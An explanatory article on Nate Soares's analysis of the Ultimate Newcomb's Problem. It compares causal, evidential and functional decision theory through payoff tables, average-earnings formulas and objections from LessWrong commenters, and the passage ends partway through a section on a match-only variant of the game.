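# Nate Soares's analysis of the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem

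## The problem, its origin and the three decision theories

The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky posed it in September 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of artificial agents, wrote a short analysis of the problem in an email exchange and later revised it for posting. Rob Bensinger posted it to LessWrong on 31 October 2021.

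Bensinger's post *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2021) mainly claims that the problem is a rare case where the two standard theories of rational choice, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), agree with each other and a newer one, functional decision theory (FDT), disagrees with both. Followers of CDT and EDT take two boxes. Followers of FDT, which Soares and Yudkowsky defend, take one and, by Soares's reckoning, end up richer on average.

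### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the original puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. A player faces a small transparent box that holds $1,000 and a big opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the big box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and it put the million in the big box only if it predicted one-boxing. On LessWrong's reference page, *Newcomb's Problem*, the predictor is an alien named Omega, who has left by the time the player chooses.

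| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the big box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in either column. But because Omega is reliable, one-boxers are nearly always in the left column and two-boxers in the right. Nozick's point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, was that the problem brings two reasonable principles into conflict. One is to choose any act that does better in every state of the world, and the other is to choose the act with the highest expected value.

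### Three readings of "if"

All three theories tell an agent to maximise expected value. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the shared rule as a single formula: after observing x, choose the act a that maximises the sum, over all possible outcomes o, of

P(o if a; x) × U(o),

where U(o) is how much the agent values the outcome. The theories part ways over what "if a" means.

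EDT uses the ordinary conditional probability of outcome o, given what the agent has observed and that the agent does a. The best act is the one that would be the best news to hear about oneself. Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time. If the agent one-boxes, the big box is 99% likely to be full, so the expected payoff is $990,000. If the agent two-boxes, the big box is only 1% likely to be full and the expected payoff is $11,000, so EDT recommends one-boxing.

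A CDT agent interprets "if a" causally. It imagines changing the act and its effects while holding the rest of the world fixed. Omega has already made its prediction, so the agent's choice can't alter it. If q is the probability that the big box is full, one-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is. So the agent two-boxes. According to LessWrong's reference page, two-boxing was the more common academic view as of 2016. Its defenders grant that one-boxers get rich, but answer that the problem rewards irrationality.

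An FDT agent treats its choice as the output of a fixed function that takes in beliefs and goals and returns an act. It picks the output that leads to the best outcome, counting every place where that output matters. One such place is Omega's model of how the player decides, which must be accurate for Omega to predict well. So when the agent imagines the function returning "two-box", it imagines the prediction changing too. It compares "I one-box and the big box is 99% likely to be full" with "I two-box and it is 99% likely to be empty", and one-boxes. An EDT agent does the same sums, but on different grounds, and that difference is central to the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem.

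### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the player's choice and Omega's prediction *subjunctive dependence*. They illustrate it with two calculators that are both computing 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design and be on opposite sides of the globe, with no signal passing between them. Anyone who sees one display 7336 can still be fairly sure that the other will too, because both are computing the same function. A stray cosmic ray could cause an error in one of them, which weakens the link but doesn't remove it. Omega's prediction is linked to the player's choice in the same way, because the player runs a decision procedure and Omega runs a good model of it.

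Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe copies down whatever a calculator in Paris displays, a different display would have led the scribe to write something different. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator is pink and one in Tokyo also happens to be pink, buying a green one for Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

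The smoking lesion problem, a standard companion to Newcomb's, shows how this affects the theories' advice. In an imaginary world, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. Standard EDT recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. CDT recommends smoking, and so does FDT, because a lesion, unlike Omega, contains no model of anyone's reasoning. FDT therefore agrees with EDT on Newcomb's problem and with CDT on the smoking lesion.

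Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a gap in FDT here. Logic determines a function's output, so an agent who asks "what if my procedure returned the other answer?" is asking about something logically impossible, like 6288 + 1048 not equalling 7336. They have no satisfactory general account of how to reason about such cases, and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. The gap causes little trouble in the simple predictor problems, where it is fairly clear what should change with the output and what should stay the same.

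### Yudkowsky's version of 2013

In Yudkowsky's post *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2013), the small box (box A) still holds $1,000, but the big box (box B) now contains a visible number, 1033. The Bank of Omega pays the player $1 million if that number is prime and nothing if it is composite. Omega selects a prime for the big box when it predicts one-boxing and a composite when it predicts two-boxing. Its predictions so far have been correct 99.9% of the time.

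A Numerical Lottery runs alongside this game. It has randomly selected its own number, which it shows on a screen. The Lottery Bank pays $2 million if that number is composite and nothing if it is prime. Both banks pay out regardless of what the player does with the boxes, so the player doesn't have to choose between the games. Today the lottery's number is also 1033.

Yudkowsky added several stipulations to rule out ways of avoiding the dilemma. The player has played a few thousand rounds before reaching one where the numbers match, so the match is no reason to suspect a trick. Omega knew the lottery's number when it made its prediction, and its predictions are also right 99.9% of the time in matching rounds, but it still chooses its own number independently of the lottery's. The player has two minutes to decide and no calculator, and a trolley runs over anyone who tries to factor the number.

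When the two numbers differ, a player can win from both banks and go home with $3 million. A match rules that out, because a single number cannot be both prime and composite:

| Both numbers are 1033 | 1033 is prime | 1033 is composite |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the big box | $1,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $2,001,000 |

As in Newcomb's problem, two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing in each column of the table. One-boxing still goes with the left column, where Omega pays, but the right column is now worth more because of the lottery's $2 million.

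The thousands of earlier rounds matter because they make the match a rare event within a longer game. Many readers who wanted to two-box were thinking about the matching round alone. Later the same day, one of the people who had tried the puzzle posted a variant, *The Interrupted Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2013), in which the player only ever sees matching numbers. The poster wrote it to separate the question Yudkowsky had asked from the one they had been answering by mistake.

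### Was it a joke?

One commenter thought the post was a parody and that most of the others had missed this, but withdrew the claim after someone writing from a MIRI workshop then in progress said it was not. The suspicion was reasonable, because the trolley comes from the "Ultimate Trolley Problem", a spoof of contrived moral dilemmas, and someone in the thread conceded that the title had begun as a joke. Others had replied that a contrived scenario can be funny and still be a fair test.

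Yudkowsky published his post on 10 September, within the dates MIRI (2013) had announced for a workshop on the foundations of decision theory (7 to 13 September). The list of participants included Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and Gary Drescher. Yudkowsky and Soares later cited Dai's and Drescher's earlier work among the forerunners of FDT. This does not prove that the problem came out of the workshop's sessions, but it makes it unlikely that the problem was purely a joke.

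The thread also showed why the problem might deserve its title. In most of the familiar puzzles, at least one of CDT and EDT gives the answer that LessWrong's readers tend to favour, and one commenter observed that people choose between the two case by case. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly remark in their paper that someone who switched judiciously between the theories could outperform either. Switching would not help in the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem, since both theories two-box. The 2013 discussion does not use the name "functional decision theory". Commenters there credited the one-boxing answer to timeless decision theory, a similar, earlier proposal by Yudkowsky.

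### Soares's restatement

Soares shortens the problem to a paragraph. He replaces the lottery with a third actor, Omicron, who chooses a number at random each day and pays $2 million if it is composite. The big box contains a number X, "whose primality you are unsure of", and today Omicron happens to have chosen X as well. The sums of money are unchanged. Soares drops Omega's 99.9% accuracy rate: Omega puts a prime in the box if and only if it predicts one-boxing, and he works out the payoffs as though the prediction never fails. This simplifies the arithmetic, and an error rate of one in a thousand is too small to affect a comparison between sums in the millions.

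More significantly, Soares's post does not repeat Yudkowsky's condition that Omega chooses its number independently of the lottery's. When comparing earnings, Soares assumes "for clarity" that Omega makes the two numbers match whenever its rule permits. Matches, which Yudkowsky's player met once in a few thousand rounds, therefore become as common as the rule allows. There was some reason to give up independence, because a player may decide by checking whether the numbers match, and Omega has to take the lottery's number into account to predict such a player. Several readers had already noticed this difficulty in 2013. But the change affects how often the puzzling situation arises, and therefore how much any policy for handling it is worth.

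### Why the player must not know

Both versions need a player who cannot tell whether the number is prime. If the player can see that it is prime, the lottery pays nothing, Omega's million is certain, and only the extra $1,000 depends on the choice. Two-boxing cannot be evidence that a known prime is composite, so the $2 million no longer affects EDT's choice. A later variant, Heighn's *Newcomb's Lottery Problem* (2022), does not need this ignorance, because the player sees the number 226, which is obviously even.

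A player who knew whether the number was prime could also sabotage Omega's prediction. They could resolve to two-box on a prime and one-box on a composite. Omega may show a prime only if it predicts one-boxing and a composite only if it predicts two-boxing, so its prediction would be wrong whichever number it chose. One commenter pointed out that, ignoring the lottery, this is the only strategy that leaves Omega no way to predict correctly.

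Yudkowsky's trolley is meant to keep the player from learning whether the number is prime, and readers looked for ways around it. Proving a number prime does not require factoring it. Since 1033 lies between 32² and 33², it is enough to rule out the primes up to 31, and one commenter did this by splitting 1033 into convenient pieces. Writing it as 1050 − 17, for example, excludes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 17, because each of them divides exactly one of the two terms. A few more splittings rule out the remaining primes, which proves that 1033 is prime. Another reader complained that the trolley makes the problem unfair, because two people who both take two boxes can end up with different outcomes if one of them did some arithmetic on the way. A third suggested a tidier method, which was to display the number in encrypted form and give the key only to Omega and the lottery's operators.

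The number 1033 is a slightly unfortunate example because it is prime. Anyone who looks it up learns that the lottery has already lost in the round described, and that Omega either foresaw one-boxing or made one of its rare mistakes. Soares avoids this by writing X instead of a specific number. But his version says only that the player is "unsure" whether the number is prime, which is weaker than a ban on finding out, and in 2021 a commenter proposed taking the small box first and spending its $1,000 on a primality test. Soares replied in the comments that, by hypothesis, the player cannot work out in the allotted time whether either number is prime. The player can, however, easily check that the two numbers are equal.

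## What each theory advises when the two numbers match

A player who sees the match still doesn't know whether the shared number is prime, and almost all the money depends on that. Omega pays $1 million if it is prime, and Omicron pays $2 million if it isn't. CDT, EDT and FDT differ over how the choice of boxes bears on whether the number is prime.

Yudkowsky and Soares write each theory as an equation, and the equations share most of their symbols. V is the value of the outcome, here in dollars, and E(V | ...) is its expected value given whatever follows the bar. Act is what the agent does, and Obs is what it has observed. The letter a is a particular value of Act, here "one-box" or "two-box", and x is a particular value of Obs, here "the numbers match". P is the agent's probability distribution over the ways the world might be. "Argmax over a" means the act a with the highest expected value.

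### CDT: $1,000 more, whatever the number is

The equation for CDT is

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x).

G is a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The do operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, changes one variable in such a graph. To imagine two-boxing, the agent sets Act to "two-box", follows the arrows from there and recalculates only the variables they lead to. Everything else keeps its old probability, including anything that has always accompanied the act.

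In the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem the arrows from the act lead only to the small box's $1,000. Omega and Omicron have already chosen their numbers. Let q be the probability, given the match, that the number is composite. Then the two acts are worth

- one-boxing: q × $2,000,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: q × $2,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,001,000

The difference is $1,000 for every value of q, so a CDT agent two-boxes without having to estimate q at all.

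Such an agent may well have an opinion about q. Anyone who follows the argument, including Omega, can see that a CDT agent will two-box. A CDT agent that understands itself should therefore think the number is almost certainly composite and expect about $2 million. But it also thinks that the number would still have been composite if it had one-boxed, and that one-boxing would only have lost it $1,000.

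### EDT: the choice as evidence about the number

EDT's equation has no graph and no do operator:

EDT(P, x) = argmax over a of E(V | Obs = x, Act = a).

The agent treats its own act as one more piece of news, alongside the match. Since Omega is right in 99.9% of matching rounds, a two-boxer is almost certainly looking at a composite and a one-boxer at a prime:

- two-boxing: 0.999 × $2,001,000 + 0.001 × $1,001,000 = $2,000,000
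- one-boxing: 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000

A commenter on *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* did these sums in 2013 and took both boxes. Two-boxing is $999,000 ahead, and all but $1,000 of that lead comes from the evidence that choice gives about the number.

CDT and EDT therefore give the same advice for unrelated reasons, and small changes to the problem would make their advice differ. If the small box were empty, CDT would be indifferent, while EDT would still favour two-boxing by $998,000. If there were no lottery, EDT would recommend one-boxing, as it does in Newcomb's original problem, while CDT would still recommend two-boxing for the $1,000.

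The figure of 99.9% is an overall accuracy rate. Strictly, the equation needs the chance of a composite after each act separately, and another commenter in 2013 complained that the problem did not supply this. The gap turns out to matter little. Write r₂ for the probability that the number is composite given a match and two-boxing, and r₁ for the same probability given a match and one-boxing. Two-boxing is then better by

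$1,000 + (r₂ − r₁) × $1,000,000.

EDT recommends two-boxing if Omega predicts at all well, because two-boxing then makes a composite number more likely. It would recommend one-boxing only if two-boxing made a composite less likely by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

This also helps answer an objection from the comments on *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*. A commenter argued that Soares doesn't say how Omega decides when to make the numbers match, so an EDT agent cannot work out its probabilities. The reply was that the agent may know the mechanism even though readers don't, and that EDT gives the same advice whichever mechanism Omega uses. The formula above supports the reply when Omega is reliable.

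The objector also found it suspicious for an EDT agent to condition on the match, since the match is part of the outcome. This complaint is weaker, because the objector wrote EDT's rule as conditioning only on the act, while Yudkowsky and Soares's equation also conditions on the observation (Obs = x). The player sees the match, so an agent that follows the equation has to condition on it.

EDT's equation leaves out any act that the agent is certain it won't perform, because nobody can condition on an event of probability zero. An EDT agent that was somehow certain in advance of one-boxing would therefore one-box, whatever the sums. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, because it makes the agent's choices depend on its prior beliefs about itself. The calculation here assumes that the agent has at least a little doubt about what it will do.

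### FDT: a different choice, a different number in the box

The equation for FDT resembles CDT's, with two changes:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

CDT applies the do operator to the physical act, while FDT applies it to a variable in the agent's model that represents the output of the agent's own decision procedure when it observes x. FDT's graph G therefore needs arrows for logical dependence as well as causal dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a general method for drawing them perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

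The other change is that "Obs = x" is gone, so the observation appears only in the name of the variable. When the agent sees a match, it learns that the output it is choosing is its response to a match, but it does not discard the possibilities in which the numbers differ.

In this problem the arrows are fairly easy to draw. The procedure's response to a match affects the agent's act and Omega's prediction, and the prediction affects the number in the big box. There is no arrow to Omicron's number, because Omicron picks it at random. A different response could therefore lead to a different number in the big box, one that doesn't match Omicron's.

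The agent can compare its two responses, holding Omicron's number fixed. Suppose Omega makes no mistakes and the agent one-boxes whenever the numbers differ, as it would in an ordinary Newcomb's problem.

| Response to a match | Omicron's number is composite | Omicron's number is prime |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | Omega shows a prime, so there is no match: $3,000,000 | Omega shows a prime, possibly the same one: $1,000,000 |
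| Two-box | Omega may show the same composite: $2,001,000. Otherwise Omega shows a prime: $3,000,000 | Omega shows a different prime: $1,000,000 |

In the bottom right cell, the agent would two-box if Omega showed it the same prime as Omicron's. Omega's rule forbids choosing a prime for an agent who will two-box, so Omega has to choose a prime different from Omicron's, and the agent one-boxes.

A policy of one-boxing when the numbers match never pays less than a policy of two-boxing when they match. It pays $999,000 more whenever Omicron's number is composite and Omega would otherwise have copied it, so FDT recommends one-boxing. The advice would be the same for an agent that two-boxed whenever the numbers differed. For that agent, a match on a prime would be the only chance of winning Omega's million.

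An FDT agent that sees the numbers match knows that it one-boxes, so it infers that the number is almost certainly prime and that Omicron will pay nothing today. It still leaves the $1,000 behind. Soares gives its reasoning in *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*: on the days when Omicron pays, the numbers will differ, and the choice of boxes has no effect on how likely Omicron is to pay.

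### Which number depends on the choice?

The three calculations differ in what they allow to change when the player imagines choosing differently:

| | Number in the big box | Omicron's number | The match |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | stays the same | stays the same | stays |
| EDT | changes with the act | changes with the act | stays |
| FDT | changes with the choice | stays the same | can disappear |

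The table fits Yudkowsky and Soares's general view that EDT agents preserve too many correlations when they imagine acting differently, and CDT agents preserve too few. Here, CDT ignores the link between the choice and Omega's prediction. EDT keeps both that link and the equality of the two numbers, which together make Omicron's random number seem to vary with the player's choice.

This mistake, if it is one, is easy to make. One person who tried the puzzle in 2013 chose two-boxing on the admittedly absurd-sounding premise that the decision could influence whether the number was prime. In 2021 a commenter on Soares's analysis thought that FDT itself would recommend two-boxing, reasoning that taking only the big box yields $1 million, while doing anything else means the number is composite, which yields $2 million.

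The reply was that this argument wrongly assumes the two numbers would stay equal whatever the player did. The number in the big box depends on the player's action and Omicron's number does not, so the player should not imagine the two changing together. That seems right as an account of FDT. An FDT agent that imagines two-boxing imagines that Omega put a different number in the box, not that 1033 has become composite.

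A commenter on *The Interrupted Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* had made the same point in terms of probability. The player controls the probability that the lottery's number is composite *given* that the two numbers match, but not the overall probability that it is composite, which determines how often the lottery pays.

Some figures that another reader tried out in 2013 make the difference easy to see. Suppose that half of the lottery's numbers are prime, and that Omega copies the lottery's number in 10% of the rounds where the prediction allows it. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected counts are:

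| | Always one-box | Two-box only on a match |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds the lottery pays | 500 | 500 |
| Matches | 50 | 50 |
| Matches on a composite | 0 | 50 |

Switching from one-boxing to two-boxing on a match raises the probability of a composite given a match from 0 to 1, but the lottery still pays in 500 rounds. Someone else in the thread noted that two-boxing only moves the coincidences onto rounds where the player wins the lottery, and costs nearly a million dollars per coincidence. A player who one-boxed on a match would still have won the lottery in those 50 rounds, and would also have received Omega's million.

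The commenter on the interrupted version concluded from this that choosing the act that does best within a given situation is normally a sound rule, but it can fail when the choice affects how likely that situation is to arise. A gain within the situation counts only in proportion to the situation's probability, and the player may be giving up a larger gain in other situations.

The same commenter described a version in which two-boxing is right. Suppose Omega lets the player in only when the numbers match, and there is no other way to collect the lottery's prize. If primes and composites are equally common, a two-boxer gets in on the half of days when the number is composite and wins $2,001,000 each time, while a one-boxer gets in on the half when it is prime and wins $1,000,000. The choice still doesn't affect the lottery's number, but it does affect whether the player is there to collect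 when that number is composite. Two-boxing therefore raises the unconditional probability of winning the $2 million, and FDT recommends it.

### But the match has already happened

A defender of EDT can answer that the player is choosing for one round, not 1,000, has seen that the numbers match, and has no obvious reason to ignore that. Of the players in this position, nearly all who take both boxes leave with $2,001,000, and nearly all who take one leave with $1,000,000. One reader asked in 2013 how two-boxing could be a bad decision given these payoffs. The reply was that the lottery is pure luck, and that two-boxing changes only the evidence about whether the player has been lucky.

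That answer assumes that an agent should disregard evidence about things it can't influence, which EDT denies. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe EDT as telling an agent to perform the act that gives the best distribution over outcomes. CDT adds the condition "holding things outside of your control fixed". They write that when the theories are stated this way, it is far from clear that EDT's policy is irrational. Pointing out that Omicron's number is outside the player's control won't persuade someone who never accepted the added condition.

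A case from Yudkowsky and Soares is a stronger challenge to EDT because it has much the same structure without the large prizes. A homeowner hears a rumour that their house has termites, which would cause $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor who knows the truth sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if one of two things is true: the house is clean and the homeowner will pay if they receive the letter, or the house is infested and the homeowner will not pay.

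Given the letter, paying means that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. But paying has no effect on the termites. It only ensures that any letter arrives when the house is clean, just as two-boxing ensures that any matching numbers are composite. CDT and FDT agents refuse to pay. To be consistent, someone who two-boxes for EDT's reasons should also pay the blackmailer, which is harder to defend because the $1,000 gets them only the good news that the house has no termites.

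EDT's advice about the match also depends on how many rounds the agent has left. One commenter on *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* argued that an EDT agent should two-box if this is its last game, but one-box if it will keep playing for a long time, because one-boxing now is evidence that it will one-box on later matches too. On the payoffs above, one-boxing now looks $999,000 worse, and each later match on a composite that the agent avoids is worth $999,000. If the present choice is a perfect guide to later ones, the agent should one-box once it expects to avoid more than one such match. That would take at least a few thousand more rounds, since matches occur only once in a few thousand.

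Another reader wondered whether EDT would recommend committing to two-boxing before the numbers appeared. It would recommend committing to one-boxing, because there is no match to condition on yet, and a plan to two-box on matches is evidence only of fewer $3 million days. Once an EDT agent saw the match, it would pay almost $999,000 to be released from that commitment.

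## What each theory earns, and whether the problem is well defined

Among players who see matching numbers, two-boxers earn more. Soares's claim that FDT agents do better is about average earnings over all rounds, including those in which the numbers differ. A defender of EDT may reject that measure, but the averages are easy to calculate and settle several of the disputes in the comments.

The simplest setup to imagine has many players who each play one round. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, stipulates that players in Newcomb's problem care only about the money from one round, which probably means that nobody plays twice. This excludes EDT agents that would one-box on a match for the sake of later rounds.

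### If Omega matches whenever it can

Soares assumes that Omega never makes a mistake and that it makes the two numbers match whenever its rule allows. Let p be the probability that Omicron's number is composite.

A CDT agent two-boxes in every round, so Omega always shows it a composite number and never pays. It collects $1,000 from the small box every time, plus Omicron's $2 million whenever Omicron's number is composite.

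An FDT agent one-boxes in every round, so Omega always shows it a prime and pays it $1 million. Omicron pays the FDT and CDT agents equally often.

An EDT agent two-boxes when the numbers match and one-boxes when they differ, so the numbers Omega can show the agent depend on Omicron's number. If Omicron's number is composite, Omega can copy it. The agent sees a match and two-boxes, as Omega predicted, and gets $2,001,000. If Omicron's number is prime, Omega has to show a different prime, and the agent one-boxes and gets $1 million.

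| | Omicron's number is composite | Omicron's number is prime | Average | Average if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $2,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 + $2,000,000p | $1,001,000 |
| EDT | $2,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $2,001,000p + $1,000,000(1 − p) | $1,500,500 |
| FDT | $3,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 + $2,000,000p | $2,000,000 |

The EDT agent does as badly as the CDT agent on composites and as well as the FDT agent on primes, so its average payoff depends heavily on how common primes are. About one in seven whole numbers near 1033 is prime. If Omicron drew its number evenly from that range, p would be about 0.86, and the average payoffs would be about $1.72 million for CDT, $1.86 million for EDT and $2.72 million for FDT.

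### If Omega matches only some of the time

In *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem*, Soares leaves it as an exercise to show that a similar ranking holds when Omega matches the numbers only some of the times it could. Let m be the probability that Omega matches the numbers when it could. The averages for CDT and FDT don't change, because those agents do the same thing whether or not the numbers match.

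For EDT, the only change comes when Omicron's number is composite. With probability m, Omega copies the number and the agent gets $2,001,000. Otherwise Omega shows a prime, the agent one-boxes, and both Omega and Omicron pay, for a total of $3,000,000. (Omega can't show a different composite, because the agent would one-box on it.) The EDT agent's average is therefore

p × [m × $2,001,000 + (1 − m) × $3,000,000] + (1 − p) × $1,000,000,

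which simplifies to

$1,000,000 + $2,000,000p − $999,000pm.

Subtracting one average from another gives the solution to the exercise:

- FDT beats EDT by $999,000 × pm.
- EDT beats CDT by $999,000 × (1 − pm).

Neither difference can be negative, so the order never changes, though there can be ties. EDT ties with FDT if pm = 0 and with CDT if pm = 1.

There is also a shorter argument, which covers every possible policy. If Omega never errs, its side of the game can end in only two ways. Either it shows a prime and the player one-boxes, for $1,000,000, or it shows a composite and the player two-boxes, for $1,000. Omicron pays the same in either case. So each round of two-boxing costs $999,000, and a player who two-boxes in a share t of all rounds earns on average

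$1,000,000 + $2,000,000p − $999,000t.

The value of t is 0 for FDT, pm for EDT, and 1 for CDT. No policy earns more than always one-boxing. If Omega were right 99.9% of the time after either choice, a round of two-boxing would cost $997,000 instead, but the theories would rank in the same order.

In 2013, a reader of *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* gave an example with p = 0.5, m = 0.1, and 50 matches in 1,000 rounds. The reader put the average earnings at $2 million for always one-boxing, $1.001 million for always two-boxing, and $1.95 million for two-boxing only on a match. The formula gives the same averages, with the third at $1,950,050 before rounding.

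Someone objected that two-boxing only on a match must always be better than always one-boxing, because the two policies differ only when the numbers match, and two-boxing pays more in that situation. The argument fails because the two policies produce matches in different rounds. In the 50 composite rounds where two-boxing on a match pays $2,001,000, the player who always one-boxes sees different numbers and gets $3,000,000.

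### OneBoxBot and ConditionalBot

Another commenter in 2013 reached the same conclusion without using probabilities. They imagined two programs playing against Omega. OneBoxBot always one-boxes, while ConditionalBot two-boxes if the numbers match and one-boxes otherwise.

An FDT agent choosing between its two responses to a match compares the payoffs of OneBoxBot and ConditionalBot. OneBoxBot never does worse, whatever p and m are, and it does better whenever Omega copies a composite for ConditionalBot.

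A second reader pointed out that this comparison assumes people can be treated as programs too. They thought the problem itself justified the assumption, because if Omega can predict the player, it knows what the player would do on seeing any pair of numbers.

CDT's case for two-boxing has the same "never worse, sometimes better" form, but it holds both numbers fixed, and two-boxing then always earns $1,000 more. The comparison of the two programs holds only the lottery's number fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that every way of imagining alternative choices has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot decide between the theories. They prefer to compare how much agents actually earn.

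The value of m still determines how much ConditionalBot loses. One commenter named the two extremes "Nicemega", which never makes the numbers match, and "Meanmega", which picks whichever number lets it pay the least. Against an EDT agent, Meanmega copies every composite, so it behaves just as Soares's Omega does. This means the assumption Soares made for clarity is also the one under which EDT does worst.

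A reader now persuaded to one-box then asked how many rounds of differing numbers would rule out Meanmega and make it safe to two-box when the numbers match. No number of rounds would make two-boxing on matches profitable. Against Nicemega the policy makes no difference, because the numbers never match, and against any Omega that sometimes copies a composite number it loses money.

### Can Omega always predict the player?

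The payoffs above assume that Omega can always find a number that fits its prediction. One commenter on Soares's post argued that it can't when the player follows EDT and Omicron's number is prime, because either choice makes the prediction wrong. If Omega copies the prime, the numbers match and the player two-boxes. If Omega shows a composite, the numbers differ and the player one-boxes.

The reply was that Omega can show a different prime. An EDT agent reacts only to whether the numbers are equal, so given two different primes it one-boxes, as Omega predicted. Going through the other cases shows that Omega always has a suitable number:

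| | Omicron's number is composite | Omicron's number is prime |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent | any composite | any composite |
| EDT agent | the same composite, or any prime | any other prime |
| FDT agent | any prime | any prime |

The same commenter was puzzled that an FDT agent who sees a match always sees a prime, since Omicron's number is supposed to be random. It is random over all rounds, but the matching rounds are not a random sample of them. Omega never shows an FDT agent a composite, so the numbers can't match when Omicron draws one.

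Yudkowsky's original wording has a more serious consistency problem, because Omega can't always be both independent of the lottery and accurate in matching rounds. Suppose a player two-boxes only on a match. The numbers nearly always differ, so an Omega that ignored the lottery would nearly always show this player a prime. Most matches would therefore be on primes, and Omega would be wrong in those rounds because the player two-boxes.

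A commenter in 2013 suggested a mechanism that comes close to satisfying both. The lottery draws at random from two equally large groups of numbers, primes and hard-to-factor composites. Omega looks at the lottery's number and predicts what the player would do on seeing each number in the two groups. It then picks its own number at random from the primes on which the player would one-box and the composites on which the player would two-box. Its choice isn't fully independent of the lottery, but the commenter thought it independent enough for the spirit of the problem.

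This mechanism also gives a value for m. Suppose there are 1,500 numbers in each group and the lottery has drawn a composite. For an EDT agent, Omega can pick any of the 1,500 primes or the one matching composite, so m is 1/1,501. The agent then sees a match about once in 3,000 rounds, which fits Yudkowsky's "few thousand". Each match costs the agent $999,000, so EDT earns about $333 less per round than FDT, out of an average of about $2 million.

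Soares calls FDT's higher earnings "a clear victory". Under his assumption, FDT earns $499,500 more per round than EDT when p = 0.5, but the gap is less than a thousandth of that when matches are as rare as in Yudkowsky's version. FDT earns $999,000 more than CDT in both cases.

### Is it one problem or many?

Several critics accepted that Omega could make its predictions but thought the problem was badly specified. One said in 2021 that it was an infinite family of problems with different payouts, and asked why Soares had evaluated the theories using a condition that wasn't part of the problem. The reply was that the condition was there for clarity and didn't affect the ranking.

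In 2013 a commenter complained that the problem does not make sense as a computer program. To predict the player, Omega has to simulate someone looking at the number in the big box, but that number is what Omega is trying to choose. The commenter recommended writing such problems as programs from the start. They agreed that no strategy beats always one-boxing on any interpretation, but they objected to the habit of leaving such gaps, which they blamed for many earlier failures in decision theory.

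Critics have made similar complaints about Newcomb's original problem. Neal discusses one by the philosopher Isaac Levi, who observed in 1975 that a predictor can be right in most cases without being reliable for both one-boxers and two-boxers. If nearly everyone two-boxes, a predictor that always forecasts two-boxing will almost always be right. Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution. Neal responds by stipulating that the predictor is equally accurate for both groups, so its accuracy doesn't depend on how many players of each kind there are. The same stipulation would fill the gap in Yudkowsky's figure of 99.9%.

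The gaps in the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem matter only if some way of filling them changes how the theories rank by earnings. In 2021, a commenter gave a correct partial counterexample, which is the case m = 0. If Omega shows a prime whenever Omicron's number is composite, an EDT agent never sees a match, always one-boxes, and earns as much as an FDT agent. Someone later conceded in a reply that the ranking may not hold in edge cases like this one.

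But a tie of this kind has little bearing on the dilemma, because it arises only when the EDT agent never faces the dilemma. As long as Omega is never wrong, an EDT agent that sees a match is looking at a composite that Omega has copied, so pm is greater than zero and FDT's average is strictly higher. The tie does show that FDT's advice depends on the small assumption that Omega would sometimes copy a composite for a player who two-boxes on matches. If Omega never would, that policy loses no money and FDT is indifferent to it.

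A further objection was that m might vary with the agent's theory. Omega knows which theory the agent follows, so it could produce matches often for some agents and never for others. m does vary very slightly in the mechanism with 1,500 numbers in each group, where it is 1/1,501 for an EDT agent and 1/1,500 for CDT and FDT agents. This does not affect the ranking, because only EDT's average earnings depend on m.

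The objector had a stronger case about earnings within the matching rounds. If Omega never matched for CDT agents, no CDT agent would ever see a match, so CDT's earnings on a match would be undefined. Ranking the theories by those earnings therefore requires assuming that Omega sometimes matches for followers of each, which isn't necessary when comparing their average earnings over all rounds.

### If the game happens only on a match

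The analysis so far assumes that the game goes ahead whether or not the numbers match. One commenter on Soares's post asked what Omega does when Omicron's number doesn't fit Omega's prediction. Omega could choose its own number, which the commenter took to be Soares's assumption, or it could wait until the next day and try again, in which case nobody would ever see two different numbers. The commenter thought a player in the second version could act as though their choice affected Omicron's number.

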